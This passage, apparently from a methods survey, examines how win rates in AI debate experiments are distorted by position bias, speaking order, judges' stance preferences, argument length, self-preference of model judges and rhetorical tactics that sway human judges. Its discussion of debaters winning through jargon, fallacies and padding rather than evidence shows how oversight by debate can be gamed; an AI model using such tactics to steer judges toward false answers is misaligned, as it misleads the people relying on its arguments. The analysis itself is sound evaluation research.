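The direction of the bias also varies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini usually chose the first response on 21 of 29 questions. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), where the judges compared summaries, the same model favored the second. Its verdict depended on the order for 329 pairs, and in 273 of these it chose whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a stronger bias, choosing the second summary both times in 794 of 908 such pairs and the first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs and a much weaker lean. An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's bias on one task and subtract it on another.

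Some reversals are noise. *Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), measures both whether a judge repeats its verdict when it sees the same input again and whether it keeps the verdict when the order changes. Without the first measurement, an evaluator might blame the order for reversals that would have happened anyway.

None of these newer tests used debates. Many of the pairs were close in quality, and the judge had no opposing arguments to weigh, so we can't infer from the rates how often a current model would reverse its judgment on a debate transcript. An evaluator who collects all four judgments can count the reversals directly.

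### What averaging costs

Averaging over both orders removes the unfairness of position bias, but the verdicts that ignored the arguments are still in the average. Suppose D₁ would win 70% of debates before a judge who always went by the arguments. The actual judge ignores them in 30% of transcripts, chosen at random, and picks A in both orders. D₁ wins one of the two judgments on each of those transcripts, so its measured win rate is

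0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.64

This is much better than not swapping. D₁'s win rate would be 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.79 if it were always A, and 0.49 if it were always B, so D₁ would look either dominant or slightly worse than its opponent depending only on the layout.

In general, if the judge ignores the arguments in a share p of transcripts,

measured win rate = ½ + (1 − p) × (true win rate − ½)

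The better debater's win rate stays above one half as long as p is less than 1, but its lead shrinks as p grows. With p at 0.3, even a debater that deserved to win every time would score only 0.85. Two judges with different values of p will therefore report different win rates for the same pair of debaters, even if they agree completely whenever they read the arguments. Detecting the smaller lead also takes roughly one and a half times as many transcripts in this example.

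### What to do with inconsistent verdicts

Zheng and colleagues handled reversals differently. They declared a win only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders, and otherwise called a tie. The rule is still in use, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it. In the example above, D₁ wins both judgments on 49% of transcripts, D₂ wins both on 21%, and the remaining 30% are ties. D₁'s score then depends on how the evaluator counts the ties:

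| Rule | D₁'s score |
|---|---|
| Average all verdicts | 0.64 |
| Count a tie as half a win | 0.64 |
| Drop ties | 0.70 |
| Count only wins in both orders, out of all transcripts | 0.49 |

Counting a tie as half a win gives the same result as averaging, because an inconsistent judge has ruled once for each debater. Under the last rule, D₁ scores only 49% although D₁ is clearly the better debater, so an evaluator who uses that rule must compare this score with D₂'s 21% rather than with 50%.

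Dropping ties recovers the true 0.70 here, but only because the judge ignored the arguments in a random subset of debates. If the judge instead chose by position in the 30% of debates that were close, where each debater deserved to win half the time, D₁'s true win rate would be 0.64. Averaging would give that figure, while dropping ties would still give 0.70 and overstate D₁'s lead. The verdicts are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them which rule is correct. The tests with closely matched answers suggest that real judges are nearer to the second case, which favours averaging.

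Dropping ties can also make a judge look more reliable. When Zheng and colleagues counted inconsistent verdicts as ties and kept them in, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 66% of the time on the first part of each conversation. Leaving out all ties raised agreement to 85% but reduced the number of comparisons from 1,343 to 859. Part of the rise is due to chance, since random judges would agree 33% of the time with ties and 50% without.

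Dropping ties does no harm when the question is only which debater is ahead, because ties favour neither. Carro and colleagues excluded them when testing whether one debater beat another more often than expected by chance. Ties do affect the size of the lead, and the researchers kept them for their Elo ratings.

### Why human trials randomise positions

A person who has just judged a debate will remember it, so a second reading in the other order would not give an independent verdict. Because of this concern about memory, Khan and colleagues never reused a story with their human judges, even for a different question, which left them with 200 usable questions. Instead of swapping the answers, they randomised their order for each transcript. They also generated a new transcript for each judge, so no two people read the same debate. A difference between the verdicts of a judge who saw an answer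 as A and one who saw it as B could therefore come from the judge, the arguments or the order.

Randomising positions, like tossing a coin over who defends which answer, matches swapping only on average. For the judge who picks A in 30% of transcripts regardless of the arguments, D₁ will be A somewhat more or less often than 25 times in 50 judgments, which typically moves its win rate by about two percentage points. Over 1,000 judgments, the typical shift is about half a point. Zheng and colleagues describe random positions as effective at a large scale.

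Evaluators sometimes randomise the order for model judges too, when a full swap would take too many calls. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) had judges rank responses from five models at once and randomised the order separately for every call. Judging every possible order would have taken 120 calls per question. Without position bias, each position would hold the top-ranked response 20% of the time, and the actual figures ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%.

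## The 2025 moral-dilemma debates: speaking order and prior beliefs

Having the judge read each transcript in both orders works only for simultaneous debates. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro and colleagues also ran sequential debates on the same questions. They first asked each model for its own view, to compare how well it argued for positions it favoured and positions it didn't.

### The questions, the debaters and the results

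The 145 questions have no answer key. Most are moral scenarios. In one, a scientist realises the military will probably use their creation for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it. In another, a guest at a friend's party must decide whether to complain about the food. The other questions call for predictions or opinions.

The four debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, judged the debates. The six pairings gave 24 verdicts per question in simultaneous debates and 12 in sequential ones. The prompts prohibited the debaters from conceding.

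To measure prior beliefs, the researchers asked each model six times for a clear stance on each scenario, in no more than 50 words. They kept scenarios on which the models answered consistently. They admit that this is a fairly weak measure of belief, and "belief" here means only the position a model states when nobody has assigned it one.

In the simultaneous debates, o3 had a side-swapped win rate of 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. Claude beat Gemini (63%) and GPT-4o (56%), and GPT-4o beat Gemini (56%). If o3 argued each stance equally often against Gemini, its 80% average means it won at least 60% of the verdicts from its less favourable side, since it can't have won more than 100% from the other. Its lead over Gemini therefore didn't depend on getting the easier stance.

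The Elo ratings put o3 first in both formats:

| Debater | Simultaneous debates | Sequential debates |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +110.7 | +107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +12.9 | +6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

GPT-4o ranks above Gemini in simultaneous debates but below it in sequential ones, so the format determines which of the two appears more persuasive. GPT-4o's 53-point lead in simultaneous debates predicts that it beats Gemini about 58% of the time, while its 6-point deficit in sequential debates predicts a win rate of about 49%.

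### The second speaker's advantage

To balance the speaking order in the sequential debates, Carro and colleagues ran a second debate in which the other debater opened. They call this a "pseudo-swap" because the debaters produce new arguments in the second debate. A true swap would show the judge the original arguments in a new order.

They then tested whether speaking second helped. Each pairing had 290 sequential debates, two for each question. If the order made no difference and the debates were independent, the second speaker's wins would follow a binomial distribution with n = 290 and p = 0.5, which has a mean of 145 and a standard deviation of about 8.5. A count below 128 or above 162 would occur only about one time in 25. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more debates than would be likely under this distribution. The exception was o3 against Gemini, a one-sided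 pairing in which o3 won 76% of the debates.

The likely reason is that the second speaker gets the last word. Because of this result, Carro and colleagues used only simultaneous debates in their 2026 experiments on scientific claims.

Going second isn't always better. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, found that the first speaker had the advantage when three models worked together on a question and settled it by majority vote. A strong model had less influence on the final answer when it spoke after two weaker ones than when it spoke before them. Those models could change their answers, so an early answer could persuade later speakers, whereas debaters with assigned answers can't switch, and the judge hears both before deciding. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, report that human judges were right 63% of the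 time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But they used only four detective stories and fixed the order within each, so differences between the stories could explain the gap. There is no standard correction for speaking order, so evaluators have to balance it in the experiment.

### What the pseudo-swap cancels

Whether the pseudo-swap makes a win rate fair depends on what happens to the answers when the speaking order is reversed. The earlier logistic model for lopsided questions shows why if we add a term c, the advantage of speaking second, to the skill gap s and the answer advantage b. A debater with the easier answer wins with probability σ(s + b + c) if it speaks second and σ(s + b − c) if it speaks first.

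Take two equally skilled debaters, so that s = 0, with b = 1 and c = 0.5. In the first debate, D₁ has the easier answer and speaks second. The second debate can differ from it in three ways:

| What changes in the second debate | D₁ wins the first debate | D₁ wins the second debate | D₁'s average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and speaking order | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Speaking order only | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
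| Answers only | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

When the debaters swap both answers and speaking order, D₂ gets the role that D₁ had, so two equally skilled debaters must each average a win rate of one half. This holds even if speaking second helps more with one answer than with the other. When they swap only the order, D₁ keeps the easier answer and appears much stronger than an equally skilled opponent. When they swap only the answers, D₁ still speaks last, which also raises its average.

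Carro and colleagues write in their appendix that they flipped all matchups so that each side argued both stances, and that in sequential debates they also reversed who opened. This design belongs in the first row of the table. In the main text, however, they write that they did not always alternate answers, which would put some of the debates in the second row.

The published prompts suggest how both could be true. The debater who opens argues for a stance it has chosen, and its opponent gets the other one. This resembles the "open debate" that Kenton and colleagues introduced, in which one debater defends the answer it would itself have given. If two models prefer the same stance, each defends that stance when it opens, so swapping the order also swaps the answers. If they prefer different stances, each defends its own in both debates, and only the order changes. A sequential win rate that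 combines both cases would still include part of the answer advantage.

The test for a second-speaker advantage has a different weakness, which would remain even if every pair of debates swapped both the debaters' stances and their speaking order. Suppose D₁ opens the first debate by arguing that the scientist should continue and D₂ replies that they should quit, then D₂ opens the second debate for continuing and D₁ replies for quitting. Each debater has argued both stances and opened once, but the case for quitting came second both times. A judge who simply prefers quitting would give both debates to the second speaker.

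Carro and colleagues argue that the assignment of stances can't explain the imbalance, because each debater argues both stances and opens at least once. Those conditions make the comparison between debaters fair, but a fair comparison between speaking first and speaking second also requires each stance to come second equally often.

The debaters' prompts described a judge with a persona designed to conflict with the models' prior beliefs, and the models often switched to the stance this persona would favor. But the judge's published prompt doesn't include a persona. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had views close to the debaters' original ones, the first speakers would often have picked the stance it favored less and left the other to the second speaker. Part of the apparent advantage of speaking second could then come from having the stance the judge favored.

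The binomial test also treats the 290 debates as independent. If the same stance comes second in both debates on a question, a judge with a fixed preference between the stances will make the second speaker win both or lose both. If this happened on every question, the standard deviation of the second speaker's win count would rise from 8.5 to about 12. Very lopsided win counts might still be significant, but all six pairings debated the same scenarios before the same judge, so five significant results are not independent confirmations.

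An evaluator can separate these effects by running four sequential debates for each question and pairing, so that each debater argues each stance once speaking first and once speaking second. With six pairings, that takes 24 debates per question instead of 12.

### A judge that keeps choosing the same stance

In sequential debates, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave on average 85.9% of its verdicts on a question to the same stance, close to the 84.5% in simultaneous debates. This measure counts whichever stance won more often, so a judge deciding by coin toss would score about 58% over 24 verdicts and 61% over 12. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored well above that, and it usually chose the same stance regardless of which debater defended it.

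Earlier judges had simpler fixed preferences. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) removed the effects of order, position and labels, and found that GPT-3.5 still leaned towards the side arguing for a motion and GPT-4 towards the side arguing against it.

When debaters trade answers, a fixed preference produces splits. Suppose each sequential verdict had an 85.9% chance of going to the favoured stance, regardless of who defended it. The judge would choose the same stance twice with probability

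0.859² + 0.141² ≈ 0.76

so about three quarters of the pairs would be splits, which can't tell the debaters apart.

For each pair of sequential debates, the researchers gave a debater 1 for winning both, ½ for a tie (one win each) and 0 for losing both. In simultaneous debates, they averaged four verdicts, so a debater could score 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1 on a question. To test whether each pairing was uneven, they removed the ties, leaving 358 decisive trials in the sequential format and 185 in the simultaneous one. If a trial is one question debated by one pairing, each format had 145 × 6 = 870 trials, so 41% of the sequential trials and 21% of the simultaneous ones were decisive.

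The sequential figure of 358 sweeps is too high for an experiment in which debaters always swapped answers. The judge gave 145 × 12 = 1,740 sequential verdicts, and about 14.1% of them, or 245, went to the less popular stance. If debaters always swap answers, a debater who sweeps a pair wins once with each stance, so each sweep includes one of those 245 verdicts and there can be at most 245 sweeps. One explanation is that debaters in some pairs kept their answers and changed only the speaking order. A judge who always picks the same stance would then give both wins to the same debater, producing a sweep instead of the split that swapped answers would have produced. This fits the statement that answers were not always alternated. The other explanation is that the researchers counted trials differently. For example, if they counted both debates in each sweep, 358 trials would be only 179 sweeps.

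In the simultaneous format, the count depends on what a tie is. If every tie had scored exactly ½, the 185 decisive trials could have moved the average pairing at most

0.5 × 185/870 ≈ 0.106

away from one half. But the six published win rates are about 0.142 away from it on average. The 185 trials are therefore probably the questions on which one debater won all four verdicts, with three-to-one results counted as ties.

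With ties removed, five of the six sequential pairings and all six simultaneous ones differed significantly from an even contest. On this reading, the simultaneous tests used an average of about 31 questions per pairing. On those questions, the judge's preference was weak enough, or the difference between the debaters large enough, for one debater to win from both sides. Results on the other questions mostly reflect the judge's opinion of the dilemma.

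### Arguing for and against a prior belief

Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. Carro and colleagues had no answer key, so they instead split each model's record into debates where it defended the stance it had favoured beforehand and debates where it defended the other stance.

All four models did better when arguing for their own stance. In sequential debates, this advantage was fairly small for o3 and Gemini and much larger for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost level with o3 when each argued for its own belief. Its overall rating was about 100 points lower, mainly because it did badly when arguing against its stated belief.

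Carro and colleagues used the win rate defined by Khan and colleagues, along with its assumption that debaters perform equally well across all questions. The belief result shows that a debater doesn't argue both answers to a question equally well, but that alone need not make the ranking unfair.

Suppose a debater's strength rises by k when it argues for the stance it believes and falls by k when it argues against it. If both debaters believe the same stance, whichever one argues for it benefits, so belief acts like an extra answer advantage and cancels when they swap sides. If they believe opposite stances, both argue for their beliefs in one debate and against them in the other, so each again gets the bonus once and the penalty once. The debater that is stronger on average still has the higher win rate, even if k differs between the two.

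The cancellation fails if arguing against a belief weakens a debater more than arguing for it helps. Suppose D₁ gains nothing when it agrees with its assigned answer but loses 1 unit of strength when it disagrees, while D₂ argues equally well either way. The two are otherwise equal, and neither the answer nor the speaking order gives an advantage. D₁ wins 50% of the debates in which it argues for its belief and σ(−1) = 27% of those in which it argues against it, so its side-swapped win rate is about 38%. On a question about which D₁ has no view, its win rate would be 50%. D₁'s rank against other debaters could therefore depend on how many questions in the dataset it has beliefs about. Carro and colleagues chose questions on which the models gave consistent views, so their ranking might not carry over to questions on which the models have none.

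Prior beliefs distort the comparison more when debaters don't swap answers. If Claude and o3 disagreed about a scenario and whichever spoke first chose its stance, both would argue for their beliefs in both debates. The evaluator would compare them only on the positions they argued best, where they were nearly level, and would miss o3's advantage in arguing for positions it had rejected.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the debaters. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may share many of their moral views, since developers train chat models on similar material and towards similar norms. A model arguing for its own belief would then often be arguing for the judge's belief too, and would win more often even with no better arguments. Swapping sides balances this preference in a model's overall rating but not in the separate ratings, because these split up the debates that the swap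 averages together.

Another result in the study suggests that the judge's prior beliefs may have affected who won. The researchers had a different model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own stance, without saying which were which. GPT-5-chat generally rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though debaters won more often when arguing for their beliefs. The researchers explain the ratings by suggesting that lying takes more effort and may lead to more elaborate arguments, which look better. If the debate judge already agreed with the debaters, that would explain why the lower-rated arguments won more often. Both explanations could be true, since the second concerns only who wins.

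Measuring the judge's beliefs would help separate its preference from the debaters' skill, and Carro and colleagues recommend this for future work. In their 2026 experiments, they recorded what judges believed before each debate and arranged for about half of the judges to start with the correct general view of the topic. A similar approach to the moral dilemmas would let an evaluator check whether debaters still do better when arguing for their own beliefs if the judge initially disagrees with those beliefs.

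### Winning in both roles without swapping them

Some evaluations report a debater's results on each side without having it switch sides on the same question. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025), for example, tested DeepDebater, a system for American competitive policy debate, in 20 simulated rounds judged by Google's Gemini. In policy debate, the Affirmative proposes a plan for carrying out a resolution and the Negative argues against it. DeepDebater won eight of its ten rounds as Affirmative and nine of its ten as Negative.

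The overall win rate of 85% gives the two roles equal weight, as a side-swapped win rate would, but the two sets of rounds used different opening cases. DeepDebater attacked human-written cases as Negative, and presented its own cases against human-written negative strategies as Affirmative. If the human opening cases happened to be weak, most competent opponents would have beaten them, and DeepDebater's wins as Affirmative don't correct for that. In a matched swap, DeepDebater would also have had to defend those same human cases.

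An evaluator who swaps sides would have to fix the plan as well as the resolution, because the Affirmative chooses its own plan. If only the resolution were fixed, the debaters would be arguing about a different proposal after the swap, and it could be easier or harder to defend than the first. Khan and colleagues similarly fixed both answers before either debater wrote anything.

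## Biases that swapping leaves in place: length, self-preference and rhetoric

Swapping balances advantages that can be assigned to either debater. The easier answer, the label A and the last word can each go to D₁ in one debate and to D₂ in the other, so they help both debaters equally. But if the judge rewards one of D₁'s habits, such as writing long arguments, D₁ benefits in both debates, no matter how the answers, labels and turns are assigned.

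We can add the habit to the logistic model as a term h. D₁ wins with probability σ(s + h + b) when it has the easier answer and σ(s + h − b) when it has the harder one. Swapping sides changes the sign of the answer advantage b, but not of the skill gap s or the habit h.

Two debaters might choose equally good evidence and reason equally well, so that s = 0, while D₁ writes 300 words and D₂ writes 100. If h = 1.5 and b = 0.5, D₁ wins 88% of debates with the easier answer and 73% with the harder one, for a side-swapped win rate of 0.81. Its win rate would be the same if both debaters wrote equally long arguments and D₁ were more skilled, with s = 1.5. More debates would make the estimate more precise but would not move it toward 0.5, the win rate that equal skill should produce.

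### Longer arguments

Khan and colleagues ran into this problem while trying to improve their debaters. Debaters that revised their drafts in response to another model's criticism won more often, but their arguments also got much longer. The researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments were better or the judge just favored longer ones.

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament with six players on 291 QuALITY questions. Each player was either Claude 2.1 or GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Elo ratings rose notably with word count, even though every player argued both answers. The researchers concluded that the judge preferred longer arguments to shorter, more truthful ones.

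The tournament doesn't quite establish that, because a longer argument can also contain more evidence. The judge hasn't read the story, and 300 words have room for about three times as many quotes as 100. A cleaner test would lengthen an argument with words that add no evidence. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment of this kind on medical answers, in which some model judges still gave high scores to long answers that the researchers had paired with unrelated questions.

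Newer judges also tend to rank longer answers higher. Ansari and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank eight answers to each of 620 questions from practising doctors. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after the researchers accounted for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list. Some longer answers may have deserved their higher rank because they were more complete.

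Khan and colleagues controlled length with strict word limits. Requesting a certain length in the prompt wasn't enough, because Claude sometimes exceeded it by 70 words while GPT-4-Turbo kept closer to it. They therefore asked for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150. They generated three candidates for every draft they needed so that enough would pass, which meant that a debater submitting the best of sixteen drafts first wrote 48. If too few passed, a program cut the overlong ones to the limit.

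This reduces the advantage but doesn't eliminate it, because a 150-word argument is still more than twice as long as a 70-word one. GPT-4-Turbo also chose among the drafts. If it favors longer arguments both when choosing and when judging, a debater with sixteen drafts will tend to submit longer arguments than a debater with one, and part of its higher win rate will come from length. An evaluator can check for this by reporting each debater's average word count next to its win rate.

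### Judges that favour their own text

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favour its own text, or a similar model's, over equally good text from elsewhere. In self-play it helps both debaters equally. In cross-play between a Claude model and a non-Claude model, a Claude judge may favour the Claude debater whichever answer it defends.

One likely mechanism for self-preference is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text like its own. If it also rates more predictable text more highly, it will favour text from its own model family even without recognising the source. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Judges gave each token about twice the probability, on average, when the text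 came from their own family. When the researchers controlled for this familiarity, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that familiarity didn't fully explain self-preference. Among the outputs they found most predictable, judges still favoured their own, clearly on a coding benchmark but only barely on a health one.

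Hiding the debaters' names doesn't eliminate self-preference. In the medical study, the judges favoured their own answers without knowing who had written them. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the preference became about 8% weaker.

### Testing for self-preference with several judges

It is tempting to measure self-preference by how often a judge picks its own text, but a good writer should win often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model could prefer its own outputs to a much weaker model's every time and be right every time. The solution is to keep the text the same and change the judge. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank that the other seven judges gave the same answer. Four of their eight judges show how far the two measures can diverge:

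| Judge | Share of competing answers it ranked below its own | Places higher it ranked its own answer than the other judges did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The other judges also ranked Claude Opus 5's answers the best, so the middle column, where it looks the most biased, overstates its self-preference. GPT-5.6 Sol had a much stronger preference for its own answers. Qwen 3.8 27B usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still slightly higher than the other judges did.

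Awuni and colleagues found the same problem in pairwise comparisons, which are closer to debates. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, Qwen seemed strongly biased and Yi hardly at all, mostly because Qwen wrote better answers. When they instead compared different judges' support for the same family, Qwen and Yi each supported their own family 7.6 percentage points more than other judges did. The average across all four families was 6.7 points.

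That figure slightly overstates how far a judge departs from neutrality, because the other judges also have their own families among the debaters. With four families, an outside judge sees the family in question face the judge's own family in one of every three pairings. If every judge adds δ to its own family's chance of winning, those pairings lower the family's average win rate under outside judges by δ/3. The measured lift is therefore δ + δ/3, so a lift of 6.7 points means that δ is about 5 points.

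A preference of that size could change the result of a close match. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the moral-dilemma debates of Carro and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-4o with a side-swapped win rate of 56%. A 5-point preference for the judge's own model family would account for most of that lead. Nobody has measured whether this judge had such a preference, and swapping sides would not have revealed it.

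An evaluator can test for self-preference by giving the same debate transcripts to judges from several model families. Suppose a Claude debater's win rate against a GPT debater is 0.60 with a Claude judge, 0.50 with a GPT judge, and 0.55 with judges from two unrelated families. This pattern suggests that the Claude and GPT judges each favour the debater from their own family by about 5 percentage points. The evaluator should then use the unrelated judges to rank debaters.

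A single pairing can be misleading evidence of self-preference. In the match described earlier, GPT-3.5-Turbo lost to Claude 2.1 when GPT-4-Turbo judged but narrowly won when GPT-3.5-Turbo itself judged. Self-preference could explain the difference, but so could GPT-3.5-Turbo being a weaker judge, since a judge that mostly guesses gives a result near one half. Across their tournament, Khan and colleagues found that changing the judge moved some debaters up or down the ranking, but they saw no clear sign that judges favoured debaters built on the same model as themselves.

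Other studies also disagree about how common self-preference is. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own outputs, nine favoured other models' outputs and three favoured neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most biased against itself. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted both human scores and the scores of unrelated judges and found no significant preference in any of the three model families it tested. In *Re-Search* (2026), which scored models in a two-player questioning game, each of three judges rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. All three judges still ranked the same model first, and one ranked its own family last.

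These studies used different models, tasks and definitions, and none of them tested judges on debates. An evaluator therefore can't apply a correction taken from them, or even assume that a judge will favour models related to it.

Comparing judges also can't show which one is right. A judge might favour a related model's arguments because it picks up something in them that the other judges miss. Awuni and colleagues checked for this by adding human annotators' verdicts to their analysis, and the family effect barely changed. But the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons, so the check is fairly noisy. Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed their physician review, so they can show that the judges disagree about the medical answers but not which judge's ranking is best.

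### Persuading human judges with rhetoric

Human judges have no model family to favour, but a debater's style can still influence them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues tested four rhetorical tactics in debates about detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal.

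The researchers wrote one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one debater's argument and rebuttal to use one of four tactics, making two versions for each tactic and side. This gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates, including the four ordinary ones.

| Tactic | What the debater did | Shift in verdicts towards that debater |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact as the standard for weighing everything else | 9.2 points |
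| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in legal or forensic language | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | Added another supporting reason, with its own facts | 11.1 points |

None of the four shifts was statistically significant by itself, and the data don't show that any tactic worked better than the others. Together, the tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the debater who used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

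Each of the 369 participants judged one debate, and 297 of them saw a debate in which one debater used a tactic. Of those 297, 174 (59%) sided with the debater using the tactic. The share was 67% when that debater spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

None of these tactics depended on which suspect the debater accused, so any debater could have used them. The experiment therefore works like a side swap between a debater who always uses rhetoric and an otherwise similar one who never does. The debater who uses rhetoric argues each side of every story and speaks first in half of the debates. This cancels the advantages of having the easier answer and of speaking first, but not the advantage of rhetoric, so that debater's side-swapped win rate is about 0.59.

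In free debates, debaters' tactics could instead depend on the answer they defend. If the false answer has little evidence behind it, whichever debater defends it may resort to jargon. Each debater would then use jargon once, and swapping would cancel the benefit. The jargon would still make the judge more likely to choose the false answer, but the debaters' ranking would be fair.

The tactics had almost no effect on average accuracy, because each one helped the true side as often as the false one. Participants were right in about 51% of the ordinary debates and 52% of the debates with a tactic. But by the earlier identity, a win rate of 0.586 means that accuracy was about 17 points higher when the debater using a tactic had the true answer. Since mean accuracy was 51.5%, it must have been roughly 60% when the tactic supported the true answer and 43% when it supported the false one.

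Participants who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time, and more confident participants were slightly more likely to side with the debater using a tactic. Experience of judging or taking part in debates made no reliable difference, and neither did familiarity with the particular bias. People who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't, though this difference was only just significant.

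Only 30% of participants correctly identified which debater had used a tactic. This group sided with that debater 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting a tactic might help people resist it, but the researchers asked only after the verdict, and some participants may have called the side they had rejected biased. Those who identified the right debater were no better than the others at finding the culprit.

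Two features of the design make it hard to tell how effective these tactics would be in a real debate. First, Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the debater using the tactic and none away from that debater, so they selected versions likely to work. Second, they left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a distortion of its claim or answer a newly added reason. Debate is supposed to work because opponents can make such replies. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to unanswered rhetoric, but a capable opponent might undo some of the effect.

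### Persuasiveness or argument quality?

These biases are arguably not errors in the win rate. Khan and colleagues define persuasiveness by the judge's approval, so if a judge prefers long arguments, the debater who writes them is more persuasive to that judge. Removing this advantage from the win rate would make it a worse predictor of who will win the next debate.

Rhetoric is also hard to separate from good argument. The verbosity tactic added a relevant reason and supporting facts. A debater who finds another good reason has improved its case, and a judge persuaded by it may be reasoning well. Jargon and fallacies are easier to condemn because they add no evidence.

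The objection is that evaluators usually want to find debaters whose arguments help a judge reach the truth, and a tactic that works equally well for true and false answers doesn't do that. In the detective debates, using rhetoric would raise a debater's win rate from 0.50 to 0.59 without changing average accuracy. An evaluator who chose the debater with the higher win rate would gain no accuracy on average, and would get worse verdicts whenever that debater defended a false answer against the plainer opponent. The problem is worse if developers train debaters to win, because training would then reward rhetoric too.

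Khan and colleagues use "persuasive" in both senses. They say that judges with a length bias favour longer arguments, "even lower quality and less persuasive arguments", which would make no sense if "persuasive" meant whatever the judge approves of. They also imposed word limits because they worried the judge's preference would make longer arguments look more skilful than they were. So they wanted the win rate to measure something closer to argument quality.

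Evaluators who want win rates to reflect the evidence should try to remove advantages that have nothing to do with it. Besides limiting length and using judges unrelated to the debaters, they could have another model rewrite both debaters' arguments in the same plain style, keeping every quote and reason, and then judge the debates again. If a debater's lead disappears, it probably came from style. The rewriting model might leave out a subtle point or repair a weak one, so someone would have to compare each rewrite with the original.

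## A tournament of twenty debaters: from win rates to a ranking

A side-swapped win rate compares only two debaters. Khan and colleagues wanted to rank twenty, which makes 190 possible pairings. Each match took 582 debates, because the two debaters debated each of 291 questions twice, swapping answers the second time. Playing all 190 pairings would have taken 110,580 debates. The researchers instead ran 40 matches and used the results to fit Elo ratings, which also predict how the other 150 matches would have gone.

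### Four rounds of pairings

The tournament had seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. Versions of the same model differed in how they produced their arguments. A version labelled bo1 submitted its only draft, while bo16 submitted the most persuasive of sixteen. A c16 version revised its draft using the most helpful of sixteen critiques, and bo4 c8 combined the two methods, with four drafts and eight critiques.

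Khan and colleagues used a Swiss tournament, a format in which debaters mostly meet opponents with similar results:

1. List the debaters from strongest to weakest. For the first round, the order came from smaller preliminary tournaments and a guess that every GPT-4-Turbo version would beat every Claude version.
2. Pair each debater with the nearest one on the list that it hasn't met.
3. Play each match with both answer assignments, and give a point to the debater with more wins overall.
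4. Sort the list by points and start the next round.

The usual number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of players, rounded up, which is five for twenty players. Khan and colleagues stopped after four because the ratings already seemed representative and a fifth round was not worth the cost.

The published results show that after two rounds, the debaters formed five groups of four, and none had met anyone outside its group, so ratings could not yet compare one group with another. The third round connected the groups by pairing debaters from different ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo (bo8) had beaten two other versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and its two points paired it with GPT-4-Turbo (bo32), which won 82% of the verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo (bo4 c8) had lost to two stronger versions of itself, so it met GPT-3.5-Turbo (bo2) and won 83% of the verdicts.

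The points decide who meets whom, but they make a poor final ranking because debaters face opponents of different strength. The middle column below counts match wins with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge:

| Debater | Matches won (of 4) | Elo rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (bo16) | 4 | 2 |
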